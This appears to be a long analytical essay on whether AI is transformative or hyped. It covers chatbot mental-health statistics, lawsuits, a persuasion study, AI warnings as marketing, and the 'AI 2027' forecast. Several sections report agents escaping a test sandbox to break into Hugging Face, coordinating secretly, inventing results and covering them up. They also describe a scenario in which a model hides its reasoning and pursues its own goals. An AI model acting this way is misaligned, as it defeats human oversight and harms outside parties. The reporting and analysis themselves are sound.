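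Even so, a model that works in many products may not be powerful enough to transform an economy, since a company could build it into twenty products that are all mediocre.

### Small rates and many users

A product with hundreds of millions of users can affect many people even if it affects only a small share of its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The rate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 would also overstate the yearly total, since many of the same people will appear in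 several weeks.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI's software looks for something rare, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. If the software wrongly flagged just one in every 2,000 users who were not in danger, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, a third of the 1.2 million. The software will also miss some people who are in danger, and OpenAI warns that its numbers may change substantially as its methods improve.

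More importantly, 1.2 million is an estimate of how many users show signs of being suicidal, and most of them may have been suicidal before they opened ChatGPT. To estimate the harm, one would need to know how often they received a bad reply and what difference it made. OpenAI tested the updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automated grader rated 91 percent of the replies acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9 percent is not the failure rate in everyday use.

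But even a much lower failure rate would matter. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. A counsellor with the same failure rate who saw twenty suicidal people a week would fail one every five weeks. ChatGPT would also help thousands of people if it persuaded a small share of the 1.2 million to call a helpline or a friend. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

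Sceptics can fairly say that any service this popular will have users in crisis, as telephone companies do, but unlike a telephone company, a chatbot writes half of the conversation. OpenAI's test results are better evidence for the sceptics' view. Between the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the October update, the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems rose from 27 percent to 92 percent. A company that finds a fault and largely fixes it within months is behaving like any other product maker. But OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, and the clinicians it asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

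### The lawsuits

Families have taken such cases to court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after becoming obsessed with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued the company's two founders and Google.

All of them agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the agreement was "in principle" and covered several families' suits. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit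 linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement compensates a family without deciding whether the chatbot caused the death, so the best-known early case produced no verdict.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege it gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI failed to warn families of dangers it knew about. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says he misused the product and broke its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT exactly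 as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with eleven other suits in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve suits until another judge could take charge. As of 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

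On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also announced suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as a familiar one from consumer law, that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. But the attorneys general also look beyond harms to ChatGPT's users. They raise the danger of agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents.

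### Whether a chatbot is a "product" in law

Whether a chatbot is legally a product is disputed, and the answer affects what the Raines must prove in their case against OpenAI. If ChatGPT is a product, they can win under strict liability by proving that a defect in its design caused their son's death, even if OpenAI was careful. If it is a service, they must prove that OpenAI was negligent, which is usually harder. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the Raines have made both claims.

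In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let the product claims go ahead only as far as they concerned defects in the app. Bosman, Park and Robinson, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, quote her distinction between the app and the "ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction is awkward to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check clearly belongs to the app, but a sentence that encourages a boy to die is both an expression and a result of the app's design.

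California courts have already split over whether social media platforms are products or services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the court held that they are services, partly because they are intangible. In a case against Snapchat, another court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. The post argues that companies that deploy the same design to millions of strangers are manufacturers, and that a service is something a person tailors to a customer's needs. A chatbot fits both descriptions to some extent, since users have different conversations with the same model.

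*K.G.M.* also offers some support to those who trust ordinary law. Although the product claims failed, in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Existing law can therefore hold a software company liable even when product claims fail. But it will leave a gap if OpenAI wins two arguments it has made in court. In November 2026 OpenAI told a federal court that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a violent user, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. A week later it asked a court in Florida to dismiss claims over a shooting at a university because established law does not recognise them, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

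Consumer products can be high-stakes, as cars and medicines are. A technology can also do great harm without being transformative. Cigarettes, for example, have killed many millions of people without changing how the economy works. The lawsuits are strong evidence that chatbots deserve more care than simple household appliances, but they are almost no evidence about whether AI will have as large an effect as the industrial revolution.

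### What fourteen minutes of conversation can do

A family can sue over a death more easily than anyone can sue over a chatbot that slightly changed a million people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much conversation alone can persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

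In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect of persuasion by subtracting the result for a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

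| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

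The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve significantly. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

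The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recounts how earlier research disagreed about whether AI persuades by tailoring its message to the person. The new results suggest that AI can persuade people without a psychological profile of them if it offers enough facts, or claims that look like facts.

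In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, though in the experiment they worked by text and with paid participants.

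Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

A sceptic could therefore accept the study and remain unimpressed. Few voters will spend fourteen minutes typing to a political campaign, and the researchers note that how often a message reaches people can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also told the AI to persuade, which most chatbot users never do. These are good reasons not to predict that chatbots will decide elections. Still, a shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation many months earlier is larger than it sounds, and hundreds of millions of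 people talk with chatbots every week, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The study refutes the idea that a system that only produces text must have small effects. Mass persuasion could in principle cause a change large enough to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but a shift of a few points on a survey is far too small.

### Free and paid versions

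Two people who argue about AI may have used different systems. Eadicicco wrote her article in February 2026, after a viral essay claimed that AI threatened every job done at a computer. She cites a June 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that only 3 percent of AI users paid for it. Subscriptions then included access to agents as well as extra messages. Anthropic offered its Cowork agent only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and OpenAI placed similar restrictions on its programming agent, Codex.

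Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compares free versions of chatbots to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid versions to a seasoned intern. He says the free versions write good summaries, but nobody should use one as a lawyer or even as a lawyer's assistant. If he is right, most people's impression of AI comes from its weaker form, and the view that chatbots are low-stakes consumer products may partly reflect which versions people have tried.

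Landay, however, sees little difference between free and paid AI, because companies keep moving their better features into the free versions. In the week of Eadicicco's article, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which it said came closer to the performance of its more expensive Opus models. Etzioni and Landay could both be right if the gap is small for ordinary questions but large for long tasks, which require an agent and not just a better answer.

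The argument from versions is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can answer any chatbot failure by saying that the critic should have used a better model. People who pay for AI are also a biased sample, since they tend to be those who already found it useful, and some of them sell it. Matt Shumer, who wrote the viral essay, runs an AI company, and he was vague about which model he had used and what kind of app it had built. When CNN asked, he said that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of medium to high complexity, which is still too little detail for anyone to repeat his test.

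Old results are a problem for sceptics too. Evans used GPT-4o for his visa question in 2024, and its errors are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. His complaint about the design of chatbots holds up better, because a newer model that makes fewer errors can still sound just as certain when it is wrong. He cites a Deloitte survey which suggests that this certainty is more likely to mislead people once they have used such systems. Personal experience can therefore make people overrate AI as well as underrate it. A report of what "AI" did is much more useful if it names the model, the product and the task.

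## Whether warnings of danger are a form of advertising

Several heads of AI companies have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and many critics consider this a sales pitch. They argue that a machine that could kill everyone must be immensely powerful, so customers and investors who hear the warning will think the product is worth a great deal. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the example of work emails, which an AI that can end civilisation could surely handle. If the critics are right, the warnings are not evidence that AI will be transformative.

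The charge that warnings of danger are advertising concerns what companies want and what their warnings achieve. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, though people on both sides often confuse the two.

### From "criti-hype" to the extinction statement

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Such critics accept a promoter's inflated account of a technology but call the technology terrible rather than wonderful. For example, someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds repeats what the app's maker would like advertisers to believe.

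AI companies issue many of the warnings about AI themselves, but the most demanding one did not come from them. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), executives from the major AI companies did not support the letter. Elon Musk did sign it, but he was reportedly backing a rival to ChatGPT and stood to gain if OpenAI stopped.

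Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a much milder statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not commit them to anything.

Critics objected at once. The columnist Brian Merchant had already written in March that for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected instead that AI companies wanted to influence regulation, because Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then got a say when politicians wrote the laws. Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing and improving something they feared so much, since AI, unlike a tsunami, is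 under human control. Emily Bender told Vice it was no wonder that corporations would want to "reframe the discussion" when regulators stood up to them.

The list of people who signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk does not fit the charge of advertising very well. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names professors who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, along with specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Most of them had no chatbot to sell, although academics can also gain attention and funding from a frightening subject. Leaders from Meta, which competes with OpenAI and Google, did not sign, even though signing would have given Meta a share of any publicity for free.

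The argument came back in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. In October, McNamee (2026), an early investor in Google and Facebook who knows how technology companies raise money, replied in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* that the industry had talked about such risks to make AI seem inevitable and avoid accountability for the harm it does. In November, Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the apocalypse was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

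Some critics accept that the warners are sincere. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the technology giants have come to believe their own myth. Seymour explains how sincere fear can serve a business. OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that if careful people did not build powerful AI, careless ones would, so the danger became a reason to start a company and raise money for it. This charge is more plausible than one of deliberate deception, and harder to refute, because proof that the warners are honest does not count against it.

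### How ChatGPT became a sensation

In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis, a political scientist at the University of Fribourg, examined how warnings and praise together made ChatGPT famous. He looked for recurring metaphors, stories and images in texts published between November 2022 and August 2024. He compared current and archived versions of six chatbots' websites, collected public statements by 17 technology figures, including Altman, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, and chose 86 New York Times articles from 866 search results.

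He found that companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything!", although the model only produced likely text and could not look anything up at that time. Journalists then discovered that the chatbots could be eerie, as when Microsoft's Bing told the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The New York Times also described the companies as rivals in an arms race more than their chief executives did. Sundar Pichai of Google told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

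The fourth element was the choice between apocalypse and salvation. The two open letters of 2023 soon reached politicians, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her main speech of the year. Bareis argues that talk of apocalypse crowded out less exciting questions, such as who owns the data and the computers. He also points out that none of the companies paused its AI development after the warnings.

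Bareis's study suggests that "advertising" is too narrow a word for what happened, since newspapers, politicians and readers all helped to spread the story. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that "you cannot hype alone". A reporter who gets more readers by writing about a frightening chatbot also benefits from the story, even if it damages the company.

The study has serious limits as evidence that the warnings are hype. Bareis interpreted the texts but did not measure their effect on anyone, and he acknowledges that he left out investment and share prices. A single American newspaper also cannot represent the world's press. The main problem is that he defines hype as "exaggerated and implausible". He therefore assumes that the predictions are implausible and shows how they spread, but true predictions could spread in the same way. He also describes people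 who hype as indifferent to the truth. That may fit some company heads, but his list includes Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

### Words borrowed from the mind

Companies can also make AI sound powerful without predicting anything. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that much of the field's vocabulary has this effect. Words such as "reasoning", "introspection" and "hallucination" have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. The audience hears the everyday meaning and imagines a mind, but if somebody objects, the speaker can say they meant the technical one. The researchers call this "glosslighting".

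Their best example is "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularised the method, though the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". The term then spread to companies' technical reports, and at least one recent model has a setting with "thinking" in its name that makes the model write longer answers.

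LaCroix and his colleagues think that universities, companies and journalists all reward the more exciting word, so people come to use it even if no one intends to deceive. They trace the habit to 1955, when John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to attract funding for a summer workshop.

They are right that such words can mislead people about how a model works. But a method with a misleading name can still be useful, for example if a model solves more problems after writing out its steps. Words can also make AI sound weaker than it is. "Autocomplete" fairly describes how a language model produces text, but few people would expect autocomplete to be able to carry out a cyberattack.

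In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording matters by showing 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written at random in either human-like or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. Bender was one of the researchers, so the team is unlikely to have wanted to excuse the industry. But the study measured trust, not expectations of what AI will achieve, and reading one short description is very different from reading years of headlines about thinking machines.

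### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its most powerful AI agents had hacted into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a computer-security test and should have stayed inside an isolated environment. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, the agents had moved through several systems over two months without anyone noticing. They also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

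Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* adds that many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway.

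The attack would be hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible. Breaking into another company's computers may be a felony, as McNamee points out, and OpenAI could have found less risky ways to look powerful.

McNamee instead thinks the AI companies were at least negligent and possibly incompetent, and the facts support him. METR found that OpenAI had accidentally given agents an impossible task, which led them to look for ways around the rules. OpenAI also failed for weeks to notice what they were doing. Many news reports used the word "rogue", which makes this sound like a rebellion and draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

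But negligence does not explain the agents' skill. However careless its owner, a system can cause an incident like this only if it is capable enough. The incident is evidence that OpenAI was careless, but this does not weaken the evidence that its agents have considerable ability.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face also bears on Seymour's argument that talk of an AI's "goals" is a sleight of hand. He holds that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that researchers merely describe a regular pattern in its output as if the model wanted something. He may be right about what happens inside a model, but Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the intrusion either way. His objection is stronger against the extinction story's longer chain of events, in which an AI system acquires new aims and pursues them for years, whereas the agents in July worked on a task that people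 had given them.

There are reasons to be cautious about the investigation. OpenAI set its terms, restricted it to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Because there was so much material, the team used AI models to help analyse it, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. The main facts are probably correct, since OpenAI's report describes the same incident, but a longer inquiry might have found more.

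The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by inventing results and trying to cover up what had happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models, so the problem is not limited to one careless company. However, nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

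### What the companies gave up

A company can easily issue warnings it does not mean, so its conduct is a better test of its sincerity. Bareis observes that the companies' conduct in 2023 did not match their warnings. The same was true in 2024, when large technology companies lobbied against a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition fits the idea that their warnings were insincere, but not Kantrowitz's suspicion that they wanted regulation.

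The record for 2026 is more mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. After the break-in at Hugging Face, though, companies did stop some of their work:

- In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This is training in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
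- Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.
- In September, after another agent got past a restriction, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models.
- On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

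Some company heads also called for a slower pace. In his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the industry coordinate how fast it advances. Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

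The pauses are poor evidence that OpenAI's managers fear human extinction, though they are good evidence that the company had trouble controlling its agents. Two weeks is a short delay, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, on 3 September. After a break-in that may have been a crime, any company would have paused to satisfy its lawyers and reassure its customers, even if its managers dismissed the risk of extinction.

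Withholding a product can also attract attention. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. The decision made headlines around the world, and OpenAI released the model nine months later. But withholding GPT-2 cost the company almost nothing, because it had no business selling language models then. By 2026 it had paying customers and rivals ready to take them. Google announced its own new model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

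Critics also say that restraint favours incumbents. If all companies slow down together, the leaders keep their lead, and a large company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a new one can. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so this is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposal closely. But the criticism does not explain why OpenAI held back a model on its own, which gives competitors time to catch up. A long delay followed by a model that stays within its limits would be good evidence that OpenAI was serious, while the release of much the same model a few weeks later would make the sceptics' explanation more plausible.

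### What warnings do to the public

If the warnings are advertising, they have not made the public like AI. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. The rest expected equal good and bad, or were unsure. Warnings of extinction are only one possible cause of this pessimism, since people also worry about their jobs and about data centres near their homes.

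Actual advertisements for AI are much more cheerful than warnings of danger. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In some, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. The companies evidently don't think that fear of extinction attracts subscribers.

Such advertising may work better on investors. Talking Points Memo's *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy?* describes dramatic claims about lost jobs and extinction as an investment strategy that has hurt the industry's reputation with everyone else. Venture capitalists look for the few companies that will upend whole industries, and they fear missing one. This explanation is plausible, and texts about AI have moved share prices. But investors also see sales figures and demonstrations, so showing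 that they pay more because of talk about extinction would require separate evidence.

Many critics also claim that fear of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

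Participants were generally much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about one danger leaves less for another.

The experiments do not refute Bareis's version of the claim, which is about newspapers and governments. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so one subject can displace another even if individual readers care about both. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether warnings work as advertising. To test that, researchers would have to show a warning to people chosen at random and then ask how capable they think AI is, or how much they would pay for it or invest in it.

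### Self-interest and truth

A self-interested warning can be correct. A locksmith profits from the fear of burglars, but the risk of burglary is real. Some critics also have a financial interest, because they sell books and newsletters, and this does not make them wrong either. Neither Amodei's position at Anthropic nor McNamee's past as an investor is evidence against what they say, Amodei about danger and McNamee about negligence.

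A suspected sales motive should reduce how much a warning changes someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 5 percent before hearing any warnings. Suppose also that companies would be 90 percent likely to warn the public whether or not the danger were real, because warnings help sell their products. A warning then gives no information about the danger, and the estimate should stay at 5 percent. If companies would still be 90 percent likely to warn if the danger were real, but only 60 percent likely if it were not, the estimate should rise to a little over 7 percent.

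The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. A sales motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if companies are more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. Critics who conclude that AI is not dangerous because companies use warnings to sell it therefore need another argument, such as Seymour's about goals or McNamee's that language models may be a dead end. A warning meant to sell AI can still be true, so it is risky to follow Bareis's advice that the best way to defeat people who hype is to ignore them.

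The people who issue the warnings deserve no special trust either. Prospect complains that journalists accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that AI developers must know best. Developers do know more than outsiders about what the latest models can do, but this helps them much less in predicting whether a future system will kill everyone, a question on which nobody has a record of success. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement, and so is Hinton's view that that figure is "not unreasonable".

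Evidence that does not depend on the word of companies selling AI would help more than further argument about their motives. METR has asked companies to log incidents like the one at Hugging Face and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, run the models involved and analyse their training data. At the time of the Hugging Face investigation, American companies could choose whether to report such incidents, according to Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who wants to make reporting mandatory.

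## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology": two forecasts of April 2025

Two long forecasts appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025, and people have relied on them in arguments about AI ever since. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people at every intellectual task by December 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did.

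When "AI 2027" was published, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo had moved to 2028, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the old date partly because it would have been annoying to change. If 2027 passes without AGI, that would count against the scenario, but they already thought this was the more likely outcome when they published it.

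### From automated coding to superintelligence

"AI 2027" follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to help with AI research. The scenario estimates that about half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, which achieve more with the same computing power. Automated AI researchers can speed up only the algorithmic half. "AI 2027" measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

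| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding better than the best engineer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some guidance from people | 10 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 |

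The multipliers are small compared with the amount of labour behind them. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments still need computing time and each extra programmer helps less than the one before. In June, algorithmic progress, which accounts for half of overall progress, is ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster.

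Much of the speed after March comes from a training loop. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies at once, and keeps the best results. It then trains a new model to reach those results quickly, and repeats the process with that model. Laboratories already did this in 2025 for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. "AI 2027" assumes that by 2027 AI will also be able to judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether a research idea was good. If it can't, the loop will work only on problems with checkable answers.

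In the scenario, OpenBrain's models also stop reasoning in written English and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers that researchers cannot read. This makes it harder to notice that the September model has goals of its own. Training had rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, but nobody could check whether it was honest. The story then splits into two endings: a hostile AI could turn on people as early as 2030, or OpenBrain keeps the AI under control and a small group of company heads and officials ends up with most of the power. "AI 2027" acknowledges that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI kept reasoning in readable English.

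"AI 2027" also presents its account of 2027 as much less reliable than its account of 2025 and 2026, which mostly extends existing trends. It says the steps of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Readers who cite "AI as Normal Technology" as proof that AI is hype have misread it. The word "normal" is misleading, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect that AI could eventually automate most intellectual work, just as machines took over most physical work, and that might well meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that only in Silicon Valley could anyone take them for sceptics.

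"AI as Normal Technology" starts its argument by distinguishing the stages of technological change. A laboratory invents a method, such as the language model. Somebody uses it to build an application, such as a code editor. People and firms then adopt the application, and over a longer period organisations and laws adapt to it. Progress in methods can be very fast without making the later stages fast, since each of those has its own causes of delay.

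Safety is one reason organizations are slow to adopt new AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software that predicts what individual people will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because users could understand them. When hospitals tried more complex tools, the results were often bad. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That made it look accurate on old records, but a doctor who has already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis doesn't need the warning.

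AI applications also take time to learn. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Much of what an AI system would have to learn in an office isn't written down, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through this process separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm.

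"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its historical model. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

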